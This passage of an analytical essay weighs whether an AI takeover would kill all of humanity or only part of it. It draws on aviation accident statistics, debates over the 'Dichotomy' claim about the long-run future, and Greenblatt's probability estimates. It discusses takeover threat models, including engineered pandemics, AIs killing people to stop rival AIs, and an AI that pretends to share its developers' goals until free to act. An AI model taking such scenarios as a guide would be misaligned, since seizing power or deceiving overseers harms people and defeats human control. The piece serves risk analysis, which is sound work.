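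Several things would link the fates of different regions. A superintelligence could attack everywhere at once, following a single plan. Levin mentions engineered pandemics and self-assembling robots, which multiply as they spread and need not stop at a border. Countries also depend on one another for medicines, fuel and spare parts. But people who grow their own food and have never had a reliable electricity supply lose less when the grid fails, and remote places are hard to reach by any method. A scientist at the research organisation RAND argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing every last person "wouldn't be that easy". How closely the regions are linked therefore depends on the weapon, and the collapse of one country's army or hospitals is little evidence of how closely they are linked.

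### Halfway extermination and the airliner comparison

Levin argues that few combinations of power and intention would lead an AI to kill about half of humanity. An AI that is weak or reasonably well aligned would kill few people, and one that is powerful and hostile would kill everyone. Technology also tends to move quickly past the point where it is just powerful enough to do something. For most of history nobody could promptly destroy a city center, but within a few decades of Hiroshima humans could do it tens of thousands of times over. Levin sees no reason why a superintelligence couldn't similarly end up with the power to kill humanity many times over.

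The range of capability that would lead to a partial death toll is wider if killing nearly everyone is much harder than killing a few. Suppose, with invented numbers, that killing 99% of people takes ten times as much capability as killing 1%, and that the AI's capability when the conflict starts could fall anywhere within ten orders of magnitude, each equally likely. Then only one conflict in ten ends with a partial death toll. If killing 99% takes a thousand times as much capability, three in ten do. The gap is likely to be larger if people are more widely scattered. An AI that grows stronger very quickly spends less time in the middle range, so it is less likely to be there when the conflict starts, unless it has some reason to attack early.

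Levin illustrates the point with airliners. The vast majority of airliner accidents kill nobody. Levin says roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill something like 35% or 50%. A plane can hit the ground at many speeds and angles, but very few of them produce forces that kill about half the passengers.

American air accident records mostly support this. *Survivability of Accidents Involving Part 121 U.S. Air Carrier Operations* (2001), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), counts survivors of accidents involving US passenger and cargo airlines from 1983 to 2000. The last column below shows passenger accidents that involved fire, at least one death or serious injury, and major damage to the plane.

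| Share of people on board killed | All accidents | Fatal accidents | Serious passenger accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 20% | 528 | 31 | 12 |
| 20% to 80% | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| More than 80% | 34 | 34 | 9 |
| **Total** | 568 | 71 | 26 |

Only 6 of the 71 fatal accidents fall in the middle, and almost half killed more than 80% of the people on board. But the serious passenger accidents are less clear-cut. Nineteen of those 26 killed at least one person. Six of the 19 killed everyone, rather fewer than Levin's "roughly half", and five killed between about 25% and 65%. (The full count includes cargo flights, whose small crews leave few ways to land in the middle.)

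Death tolls in plane crashes cluster near zero and near everyone on board because all the occupants share one fuselage and one impact. In seven of the 26 serious accidents, the NTSB judged that the impact forces made the crash unsurvivable. Partial death tolls are more common when the danger takes minutes to spread and people can respond. In a 1991 accident in Los Angeles, 67 people survived and 22 died, all but one of them from the fire.

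A war across a planet would last far longer than a plane crash and affect people in very different circumstances, so its death toll may be more like that of a year of plane accidents than that of a single flight. In 1985, seven fatal accidents each killed most of the people on board, but only 34% of everyone involved in an accident that year died. The figure was about 10% in 1989 and 1994, and zero in 1998. Several all-or-nothing events add up to a partial toll when their outcomes differ. Human history has many partial tolls too. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* lists 17 wars, famines and epidemics that each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade. None of them involved a single attacker that could reach everyone. If a superintelligence could do that, the toll might be more like a single flight's, with almost everyone or almost no one killed.

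Airlines have also had many chances to learn from their accidents. According to AeroSafety World's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020), the fatal accident rate of US airlines has fallen by about four-fifths from its 1983–2000 level. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast aviation with AI because investigators can find out why a plane crashed, but nobody can yet find out why an AI misbehaved.

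### An AI that acts irrationally

Many arguments that some people would survive assume that a rogue superintelligence would carefully weigh its options and decide that killing everyone isn't worth the trouble. Levin doubts that it would be so rational. Levin says that when today's AI systems defy people, they are usually hallucinating or have slipped into a psychotic or knowingly malicious persona. A future system might run a high-energy physics experiment, get a result that overturns its understanding of the world, and set out to kill everyone even at great risk to itself.

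An AI would have a practical reason to hold back from killing everyone at first, because it would rely on people for electricity, chips and repairs. AI Impacts argues in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* that a transformative AI that killed everyone before it could run its whole supply chain might destroy itself too. A calculating AI would wait until it no longer needed people, but an irrational one might go ahead anyway. AI Impacts compares this to murder-suicide, which does happen among humans.

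But an AI that wanted to kill everyone might fail, and irrationality makes failure more likely. A deluded AI might attack too early or follow a plan that couldn't work. If it killed the technicians who kept its data centers running, it might break down with much of humanity still alive. Other delusions might lead an AI to want worship or revenge, which require living people. Levin claims only that "some significant fraction" of misaligned AIs would turn out like this. That is a reason to put more probability on extinction, but also on outcomes between the two extremes, because botched attempts would kill some people and leave others alive.

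## The argument that the long-run future is either very good or worthless

A botched attack that killed half of humanity would be a partial disaster in terms of deaths. The long-run value of the future could still end up near one extreme, because the survivors might rebuild and have a very good future, or might never recover. So a two-outcome model might be right about the long run even if it is wrong about deaths.

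Bostrom raised this possibility in a 2013 e-mail about his rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, had objected that smaller changes might also last. For instance, a few men wrote the US Constitution and could easily have written a different one, but later generations find it hard to change. Bostrom replied that the concept of existential risk is most useful if plausible futures divide "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", one very good and the other very bad. If futures varied continuously, people would need "a more complicated calculation".

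Bostrom thought extinction was "quite dichotomous" and mentioned the idea that many good enough civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. But in the same e-mail he allowed that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, and that the value of the future might vary with them. Beckstead agreed that this was a key question and thought only someone highly confident in the two categories could rely on them.

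MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, turned Bostrom's remark into a precise claim, Dichotomy, in order to argue against it. The claim is about how much difference intelligent life that began with humans makes to the value of the universe, and it has two parts:

- Possible futures form one cluster near zero and another at some high value, with little probability in between.
- Nothing people do can move the future outside those clusters.

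If both are true, then improving the futures in which humanity avoids catastrophe achieves little compared with making catastrophe less likely. The second part requires more than a forecast with two peaks. Suppose a forecast gives a 50% chance of a worthless future and a 50% chance of a near-perfect one, but a bad treaty on the ownership of space could turn the near-perfect future into one that is 60% as good. Dichotomy is false in this case.

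The cluster near zero also includes futures with people in them. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of an AI that takes control and preserves humans much as humans have preserved giant pandas.

### Do surviving societies converge?

The first argument for Dichotomy is that any society good enough to achieve, say, 1% of what is possible would go on to achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to an object passing a planet, which either comes close enough for gravity to pull it in or escapes, but doesn't stay suspended halfway.

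Great wealth might be what pulls societies in. People get less and less out of extra spending on themselves, but someone who wants to do good can always do more of it. Suppose that someone who spends $x$ on themselves and $y$ on doing good has utility

$$U = \ln x + 0.001\,y$$

This person cares very little about doing good and would spend their first 1,000 units of wealth on themselves. After that, another unit of private spending adds less than 0.001, so they give the rest to doing good. With 2,000 units they give away half, and with a million, 99.9%. If future people are immensely rich and nearly all of them have some slight wish to do good, most resources would go to good ends.

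MacAskill and Assadi answer that other desires can be just as hard to satisfy. Someone might want to live as long as possible, or to collect as many galaxies as they can. Many people might each want to be the richest person alive, and no amount of wealth would satisfy all of them. Those who do spend their fortunes on what they think is right may be mistaken and, for example, build endless temples to their god. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid any argument that could change their mind.

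A forum user called simon 1 suggests another way that moral views could converge. People who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, would learn from one another's evidence and might come to hold similar views. (Evidence wouldn't settle a disagreement between people who simply want to help chickens and people who simply want to help cows.) They could also converge on a mistake, in which case surviving societies would still be alike but could cluster at a disappointing level. But this kind of convergence requires almost everyone with power to have this open-ended wish to do right, and one exception, such as the dictator, may be enough to prevent it.

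History gives some support to a more modest kind of convergence. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, argue that markets and democracy tend to steer societies away from disaster, often in ways nobody could have predicted. Marx saw real forces pushing down wages and concentrating wealth, and predicted a crisis. Since then, wages have risen greatly and democracies have built welfare states. Goldstein and Salib expect the same institutions to keep correcting mistakes after advanced AI arrives.

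If they are right, a surviving society is less likely to end up near zero, but avoiding the worst outcomes is much easier than reaching the best ones. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and finm (2025) point out that today's rich world keeps tens of billions of animals a year in miserable conditions on factory farms, and that this suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Someone who gives animals less weight would rate the present higher, but could hardly say that growing wealth has so far brought societies close to 90% of what they could achieve.

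### A low ceiling on value

Dichotomy could also be true because a near-perfect future is easy to reach. In one possible future, a hundred billion people are free, safe and wonderfully happy on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. Few people would give up a guarantee of this future for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. That suggests this future would already have a large share of the value a future could have.

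MacAskill and Assadi write this kind of view as

$$V = f\left(\sum_i v_i\right)$$

where $v_i$ is the wellbeing of person $i$, and $f$ is a function that always rises but never passes a ceiling. One such function is $\tanh$, which levels off at 1. Suppose that the hundred billion happy people have a total wellbeing of 2 on some scale. Their world then has a value of $\tanh(2)$, or 0.96, so a world ten times as large could be only about 4% better. If most surviving societies were at least that large and that happy, nearly all of them would be close to the ceiling.

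A world only a tenth as large, however, would have a value of 0.20. Most surviving societies reach the top cluster only if the ceiling is low enough. But if the ceiling were so low that the present world had nearly reached it, the long-run future could be little better than the present, and Dichotomy would matter little. The ceiling must therefore fall in a fairly narrow range.

It is also unclear what the sum should include. If it covers everyone in the universe, including ancient societies and any alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. A curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so twice as much human happiness would be about twice as good, and the ceiling would not make good futures similar in value.

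Suffering is a bigger problem because, even if there is a limit to how good the world can be, there doesn't seem to be a limit to how bad it can be. Ten times as many tormented beings seems about ten times as bad. Terrible futures would then form a long tail below zero instead of a cluster. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that about $10^{22}$ star systems are within reach. If a happy Earth is close to the limit of how good the world can be, a universe filled with suffering would be more than $10^{22}$ times as bad as the best future is good. Even a one in $10^{22}$ chance of it would then make human survival bad in expectation, which is an odd result for an argument that defends survival as the good outcome.

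simon 1 doubts that the far future would contain vast numbers of miserable lives, because beings who would rather be dead could usually end their lives. The exception is suffering that someone creates on purpose, as a threat against people who care about it. But calling such futures very unlikely doesn't solve the problem when the chance has to be smaller than one in $10^{22}$.

Good things and bad things might have separate ceilings on how much they can count in total. MacAskill and finm find that, on a natural model of this, using even one part in $10^{22}$ of resources for bad ends would keep the future from being mostly great. Only a few views with a ceiling imply that a near-perfect future is easy to reach, and those views have other serious problems.

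### The best use of resources

According to the third argument, a near-perfect future is very hard to reach, and almost everything else is nearly worthless in comparison. MacAskill and Assadi use *valorium* to mean whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be a kind of computer that produces as much pleasure as possible from each joule of energy. Suppose it produces a thousand times as much value as anything else people are likely to make. Then a society that fills the universe with something else gets at most 0.1% of the possible value.

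Yudkowsky made a related argument earlier, in the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He argued that human values have many parts, and that a future missing just one of them could lose almost all its value. For example, an AI given every human value except the dislike of boredom might find one excellent experience and repeat it forever. He compared this to dialling a phone number with one wrong digit, which doesn't connect you to someone similar to the person you wanted.

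MacAskill and finm make a similar claim by treating the value of the future as a product of many factors. A society has to make the right decisions about the rights of digital minds, population size, the balance between happiness and suffering, and much else. A very low score on any one factor makes the product low.

But multiplying factors together doesn't by itself produce two clusters. Suppose a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Then 92% of futures have less than a tenth of the possible value, and fewer than one in a thousand have more than half. This distribution has one peak near zero and a thin tail of higher values.

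A second peak requires something that makes all the factors go well together, such as a society that reasons carefully about each of these decisions and acts on its conclusions. The third argument therefore depends partly on the first. Carl Shulman makes a related point in a comment on MacAskill and finm's essay. If value were extremely fragile, fixing one mistake might raise the future's value from a ten-billionth of the best possible to a billionth, which is still almost nothing. Shulman thinks protecting a society that would otherwise get things right would achieve much more. MacAskill replies that this depends on the number of factors, and that correcting one of five, rather than one of a hundred, could matter a great deal.

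On valorium, MacAskill and Assadi warn against confusing possible uses of resources with likely ones. Almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, but General Motors makes cars because it sets out to. Future people will also choose what to make, and some will try to make something good.

There is little evidence on how much better the best things are than the rest. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But twice is far less than a thousand times, and people's sense of light, sound and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus.

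MacAskill and Assadi also propose a choice between two lives. One is ten years as good as the best moments you have ever had. The other starts with three days of the best experience possible and is neutral on balance for the rest of the ten years. The second contains more happiness only if the best possible experience is more than about 1,200 times as good as your best so far. Most people would probably take the first, but they may be unable to imagine the second. There is no evolutionary reason for humans to be as happy as a mind could be. *Against Maxipok*, a summary by Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, concludes that the idea "isn't obviously wrong, but we wouldn't bet on it".

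### Dividing the universe among groups

MacAskill and Assadi have two further objections that apply more widely. The first is that several groups might share the universe. If the groups that make valorium control 30% of it and the rest make things of little value, the future has about 30% of the possible value. Other splits are possible too, so the future could have any value in between, even if each group produces either great value or almost none. A single person could likewise use some of their resources well and waste the rest.

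The split might also be permanent. Star systems are so far apart that a small group could perhaps defend its own system against a much richer attacker, for example by surrounding it with clouds of dust. Goldstein and Salib are less sure that early owners would keep what they had seized. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today, because trade and competition move resources to new owners. But trade moves resources to the highest bidder, who may not be the one who would use them best.

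simon 1 argues that division could actually support Dichotomy if there were enough groups, because their differences would average out. Suppose that each group has a 30% chance of using its resources in the best way, and that the groups are equally large and don't influence one another. The number of groups then makes a great difference:

| Number of groups | Share of possible value if humanity survives |
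|---|---|
| 1 | 0% or 100% |
| 10 | usually between 15% and 45% |
| 10,000 | almost always between 28% and 32% |

With 10,000 groups, nearly every future in which humanity survives to settle space is about 30% as good as it could be, and those in which it dies out first are worth nothing. The distribution again has two clusters. The upper cluster is far below the best possible value, but Dichotomy only requires it to be high.

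This reply works if the groups are independent. If they all left Earth with the same religion, or relied on AI systems from the same company, their choices would be linked and their average could end up almost anywhere. A single group could do little to change the average, but something that influenced all of them before they left could change it a lot. Raising each group's chance from 30% to 40% would move the upper cluster by ten points, which Dichotomy rules out. The reply therefore supports a two-peaked forecast better than it supports the claim that nobody can change where the peaks are.

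### Averaging over uncertainty

The second general objection is that nobody knows which of these views is right. Suppose a planner thinks a two-peaked view and a spread-out view are equally likely. The table gives invented percentage chances for each kind of future.

| View | Near zero | In between | Near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-peaked | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Spread-out | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Average of the two | 35 | 30 | 35 |

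The average places a substantial share of futures between very good and worthless. Some doubt about Dichotomy is enough to produce this result, although a planner who was 95% sure of Dichotomy would place only 3% of futures in that range.

MacAskill and Assadi admit that this argument is "too quick", because the best future may not be worth the same on both views. Suppose the best future on the two-peaked view is worth a thousand times as much as the best on the spread-out view. On a single scale, every future the spread-out view predicts would be worth at most 0.1% of the maximum. Averaging the two views would put 75% of futures near zero, 25% near the top and almost none in between, so Dichotomy would still hold despite the planner's doubts.

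Whether the stakes are higher if Dichotomy is true depends on the argument for it. MacAskill and Assadi see little reason to think the first argument raises them. For the other two, the answer depends on how we compare amounts of value across moral theories, and philosophers have proposed several methods. None of the methods MacAskill and Assadi consider implies that a low ceiling on value, as in the second argument, makes the best future more valuable. But two of them do make it more valuable if valorium is far better than everything else, as in the third. One sets the theories to agree on the value of some ordinary difference, such as whether someone stubs a toe, and the other sets them to agree on how widely the value of outcomes varies.

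But the same reasoning would give even more weight to a theory on which valorium is a hundred thousand times as good as most things, and still more to one on which it is ten billion times as good. Unless these theories become less plausible faster than their stakes rise, the most extreme ones dominate every decision and the expected value of the future has no finite limit. MacAskill and Assadi think this suggests a problem with the comparison. They may be right, but there is no agreed alternative, so the claim that uncertainty fills in the values between very good and worthless is weaker than it first looks.

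### A weaker form of Dichotomy

The strict version of Dichotomy may also be an unfair target. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt finds it relatively implausible and doubts that Bostrom would have accepted it. Cotton-Barratt has more sympathy for a weaker claim about *lock-in*, which happens when the world enters a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. The claim is that most things whose lock-in would predictably harm the long-run future would leave it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. If so, almost any lasting mistake would count as an existential catastrophe.

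This version allows exceptions. Cotton-Barratt mentions an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't, and MacAskill and Assadi mention a world government that prevents extinction but makes the future 5% worse. This version suits a model better than the strict one because a model only has to be accurate enough to guide decisions, and scoring a future at zero when it has 8% of the possible value is a small error. But Cotton-Barratt presents it as an intuition, and the main reason to believe it is that value is fragile. If value is less fragile, a lock-in could easily leave half of the possible value intact.

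### Distant value and the discount rate

Even if Dichotomy is true, it doesn't justify the binary extinction term in a typical growth model, because the model gives little weight to the distant future. The value in Dichotomy comes from what civilisation does over millions or billions of years. A model that discounts the future at a rate $\rho$ multiplies wellbeing $t$ years from now by $e^{-\rho t}$. If wellbeing stays the same every year, the share of total welfare that comes after a given date is:

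| Discount rate | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 3% | 5% | 0.00003% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.000000001% |

In a model with a 3% discount rate, 95% of welfare comes from the first century. The bloodless takeover that leaves people comfortable but bars them from settling space would leave most of that welfare intact. A planner who valued this future the same as extinction would greatly undervalue it by the model's own measure. The clusters that matter for the model would have to be in deaths and living standards over the next century or so, which Dichotomy does not cover.

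Very fast growth in population could change this. Suppose people settled a thousand new worlds, each as valuable as Earth, which began to flourish 300 years from now. At a 1% discount rate, they would add as much welfare as 50 Earths today, so whether humanity settled them would matter more than anything that happened on Earth. At 3% they would add about an eighth of one Earth, and at 5% almost nothing. But Jones's model has a fixed number of people and no space settlement, so it leaves out this source of value at any discount rate.

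Many people don't base their case for or against AI on the distant future. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, supports faster AI development largely because it could bring better medicine and greater prosperity to the billions of people alive now. On that basis, a takeover that left these people alive and well would be very different from one that killed them, even if both ruined the next billion years.

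## The argument that many people could survive an AI takeover

Some of the people who worry most about a takeover don't expect it to kill everyone. Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI in September 2026, predicted in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) that humanity would permanently lose control of superintelligence if companies built it before alignment became more reliable. He warned that "most people could die" as a result, but treated mass death only as a possibility. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported these remarks alongside Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction, although Christiano was describing a different outcome.

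In the 2025 Redwood Research notes that Levin was answering, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of living people on average, compared with Levin's 89%, and would have about a 25% chance of killing everyone. For the 25% estimate, extinction means that the takeover leaves every human dead within 300 years. Greenblatt also counts people as dead if an AI turns them into someone very different against their will, but not if they agree to become *uploads*, with their brains scanned and run as software.

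### How a takeover could kill people

Some people might die because killing them helps the AI win. A weaker AI has more reason to do this, since it can't be confident of victory while its opponents are alive. But killing fewer people might also help it win, for example by keeping human allies on its side while it still needs them. Greenblatt points out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Commenters on LessWrong reply that coup leaders want a population to rule and fear sanctions if they massacre it, and that an AI would have neither reason for restraint. One of them expects a rogue AI to release an engineered virus as soon as it has enough robots, because its later plans would be easier without humans.

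Greenblatt answers that mass killing could provoke a strong response, so an AI that was steadily gaining power might do better to wait. Greenblatt also asks whether killing 90% of people would improve the AI's chances much more than killing 30%. If not, the AI could stop partway.

Others might die after the takeover if the AIs built factories and power plants so fast that the waste heat boiled the oceans, or if they took the Earth apart for materials. Levin thinks people would fight desperately to prevent this, but Greenblatt is describing a time when the AIs already have effectively all power and resistance would be hopeless.

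An AI might also specifically want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Humans feature heavily in its training, so it could end up with strange preferences about them, such as wanting to rewire everyone's brain to approve of it. Greenblatt thinks an AI that reflected on its values would probably settle on something less specific, and he puts the chance of many people dying from this cause at only 8%, and of everyone dying from it at 4%.

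### The cost of keeping people alive

Industrial expansion causes more of the deaths in Greenblatt's estimate than anything else, but an AI could prevent those deaths while giving up very little. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would lose some resources during a delay because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep moving permanently out of reach. As a rough illustration, suppose a year's delay loses the AI one part in 10 billion of everything it could ever reach. A month's delay would then lose it about one part in 120 billion.

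Greenblatt's own figure is well under a billionth of eventual resources. Saving the Earth's environment as well would cost more than moving people into shelters, but probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might cost a trillionth. The condition for an AI to spare people is then

$$w > c$$

where $c$ is the share of its resources that sparing them would cost and $w$ is the largest share it would be willing to give up for them.

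A tiny $c$ doesn't help if $w$ is zero. Yudkowsky makes this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* with a calculation about sunlight. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap to light the Earth would mean giving up about $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$ of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's \$170 billion fortune is about \$77, which he can easily afford but has no reason to send you.

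Humans might not be able to trade their work for the sunlight they need. Economists teach that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but this doesn't guarantee that a worker produces enough to cover the cost of staying alive. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but the work of many horses was worth less than the hay they ate.

Yudkowsky rejects the claim that people will be safe because the solar system is large. He accepts that the resources required would not stop an AI that wanted to keep people alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Greenblatt agrees that all humans would die if the AIs had no motive at all to spare them, but the two disagree about $w$.

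Christiano and Soares argued about this in 2023, in the comments on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*. Christiano thought a takeover could well kill billions of people, but that this was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". Soares had explained why an indifferent AI would kill people, but had not addressed how likely an AI was to be completely indifferent. Christiano pointed out that people would spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's resources, about \$100 a year, on all sorts of goals, including helping aliens and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would let anyone be confident that an AI wouldn't care even that much about people.

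Soares replied that the post was meant to cover only a truly indifferent AI. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans", but expected it to build an improved imitation, which he would count as killing us. He also said he couldn't confidently rule out a small future for humanity on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. So part of the gap between 50% and 99% comes from what each of them means by death.

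Soares also suggests that an AI might kill people to stop them from building a rival AI, but here too it could achieve its goal without killing them. Another participant in the discussion noted that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human using far less than a trillionth of its resources.

### What training might leave behind

An AI that takes over has gone badly wrong, but it could still put some weight on human survival. A commenter beneath the Redwood Research notes describes such an AI, using made-up numbers. It counts each living person killed as a loss of 1 point, and it values a star at 1,000 points if it uses the star itself but only 10 if humans do. This AI would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people, but it would never give them a star to use as they liked. It would therefore have a strong reason to take over, and would then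 leave people just enough to live on.

An AI learns its values from examples, including a vast amount of human writing, and further training rewards it for behaving well. Greenblatt thinks this process is reasonably likely to leave the AI with a small preference for respecting the wishes of creatures that already exist, even if companies put no more effort into alignment than is good for business.

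Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives a reason to think that errors in training might be modest. People disagree about what matters, and might still disagree however long they thought about it. Leaving the future to an AI whose values fell within the human range would therefore be no worse, on average, than leaving it to some other human. Imperfect alignment would not necessarily be disastrous, because the outcome also depends on the size of the error.

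Grace also questions Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. She compares his example of an AI that has every human value except a dislike of boredom to a drawing of a face without a nose. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but an AI that has learned from many photographs almost never does, and the mistakes it makes are much smaller. By analogy, an AI that learned human values from examples might give slightly too much weight to satisfaction and too little to joy, but it would be unlikely to leave out a whole value.

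Grace allows for an exception, because training could produce an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals until it is free to act. Its real values could then be almost anything. Grace's argument also supports a good outcome without a takeover more directly than a takeover with survivors. It is still relevant here because errors in an AI's values can be small or large, so some AIs may have values bad enough that they seize power but not so bad that they let everyone die.

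The commenter with the 8 million stars doubts that many such AIs would take over. If developers knew how to make an AI care about people in the right way, the commenter expects that no takeover would happen, so a takeover is evidence that alignment went badly. Suppose that 80 out of 100 AIs care about human survival and 20 don't, and that 10% of the caring ones and 90% of the others would take over. Then 8 AIs that care and 18 that don't would take over, so the chance that an AI that takes over cares about human survival is only 31%.

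This objection is strong if the AI cares a lot about people but weak if it cares very little. Giving up a billionth of its resources for human survival would hardly deter an AI from seizing power. If AIs that care slightly take over as readily as indifferent ones, the share of AIs that care stays at 80%.

It is also unclear whether an alien kind of caring would help people. *Niceness is unnatural* argues that human kindness depends on many details of how human minds work. A very different mind would probably fill in those details differently, and the result might be far from anything humans would recognise as niceness. Greenblatt replies by imagining that humans meet aliens who simply want to go on living on their planet, and asks whether humans would do something to them that the aliens thought was as bad as death. Greenblatt thinks respect for the wishes of existing creatures is a fairly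 natural value, while the critics think it is a very specific one, and both sides have only humans as an example.

### Help from outside

An AI that didn't care about people might spare them because someone else cared about them. For example, it might one day meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humanity alive. Some philosophers and AI researchers also take seriously the idea of *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each predict what the other would do and act as if they had made a deal.

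This strange possibility does a lot of work in the argument for survival. In a later exchange in the comments on the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on human survival at only about 35%. Greenblatt gave about 75% to the chance that trade would provide the motive, provided that the AIs cared about acausal trade and that nobody was paying more for a different outcome. If the two chances are independent and those conditions hold, the chance of at least one motive is

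$$1 - 0.65 \times 0.25 \approx 0.84$$

Without trade it falls back to 35%.

The other person in that exchange objected that bidders might want different things, such as people in a zoo or unaltered frozen copies of them. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that humans considered as bad as death. The commenter beneath the Redwood Research notes is less hopeful, putting the total chance of an AI caring "even a little bit" at 10–15% at most. That total includes 5–10% for motives that involve aliens, and 1% each for values left by training and for trade with humans in other branches of reality.

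### When slight concern is not enough

A slight preference for something doesn't always lead to spending anything on it. A LessWrong commenter explains this with fruit. If you value a peach at \$5 and an apple at 5 cents, and you don't need variety, you buy only peaches rather than spending 1% of your fruit budget on apples.

About $10^{22}$ star systems are within reach, and a trillionth of them is 10 billion. If sparing people meant giving up a trillionth of everything, the AI that values people at 8 million stars would let them die. It cares a great deal about people on an absolute scale, but the universe is so large that this isn't enough.

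Greenblatt replies that the argument is about a different sort of caring, in which an AI will devote a small *share* of its resources to others, however large those resources become. Many people care about others in this way. Even those who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Another commenter thinks this sort of caring is a quirk of human minds that would handicap a superintelligence. Greenblatt accepts that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to spare the humans already using some of it.

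Greenblatt gives three more ways in which slight concern could fail. One is impatience. The cost of a month's delay is tiny only if the AI cares about the distant future nearly as much as the present. If it discounted the future at just 1% a year, a month's delay would cost it about 0.08% of everything it valued, more than 800,000 times as much as a billionth. (Impatient AIs would also have less to gain from a long campaign to seize power, and would be readier to accept a deal with humans, so Greenblatt thinks they are less likely to take over.)

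Competition between AIs could have a similar effect. If several AIs were racing to expand, one that paused for a few days to protect people might lose a large share of the universe to its rivals. Every AI might prefer that people survived, but without an enforceable agreement, none could slow down without risking falling behind. In 2023 Christiano thought that conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expected one AI to gain a decisive lead so quickly that there would be no long fight over resources.

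An AI could also simply neglect to keep people alive. Human organisations are bad at carrying out very minor aims unrelated to their main work, even when those aims require very few resources, and AIs might have the same weakness. Greenblatt thinks this is plausible but unlikely.

### How Greenblatt reaches one half

Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that AIs are at least slightly motivated to keep people alive and, if they are, about a 20% chance that this motivation isn't enough. The chance that this motivation spares people from industrial expansion is therefore $0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.68$, or roughly 70%. There is also perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs would give up more than a thousandth of their resources for people, which would overcome most of the obstacles. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly. After these adjustments, Greenblatt arrives at a 25% chance that expansion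 kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Share of people killed on average |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | about 30% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | about 25% |
| Active motives to kill | 4% | small |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, about 35% of people die on average. Expected deaths are therefore

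$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

or about half of humanity. Greenblatt doesn't show where the 35% comes from, but the table gives roughly the same answer. Without the cases of extinction, expansion kills about 16% of people on average, the takeover itself about 21%, and active motives perhaps 3%. If these are independent, the share who survive is $0.84 \times 0.79 \times 0.97$, or 64%, so 36% die.

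The result is most sensitive to the 85% chance of slight concern. If that chance is only 15%, as the sceptical commenter thinks, people survive the expansion because of that concern in just 13% of takeovers, even with the lower failure rate. Deaths would then be close to Levin's forecast.

An average of 35% also doesn't show that partial death tolls are common. The same average would result if 35% of the remaining takeovers killed nearly everyone and the rest killed nobody. Greenblatt does give a 10% chance that expansion kills a large share of people but not all of them. Some rougher figures that Greenblatt gave in the 2023 discussion, and later revised downwards, say more about the distribution:

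| Share of people killed in a takeover | Greenblatt's revised 2023 probability |
|---|---|
| Half or less | 60% |
| More than half, up to 99% | 20% |
| More than 99% | 20% |

So one takeover in five kills most people while leaving more than 1% alive. That is well short of an even spread, but far more than a model with two outcomes allows. (The top row could still include many takeovers that kill hardly anyone.)

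Greenblatt became somewhat more pessimistic after publishing the 2025 notes. In the comments, he raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity from roughly 25% to 35%, and put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at about 25%. If the second figure also refers to expansion alone, the total chance of extinction is about 32%.

### Whether the difference should change what people do

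Greenblatt thinks that expecting fewer deaths from an AI takeover usually shouldn't change how hard people try to prevent one. He argues that someone who moved from expecting 90% of people to die to expecting 25% should still try hard, because 25% would be about 2 billion deaths and the survivors would still lose control of their future. Christiano has said much the same.

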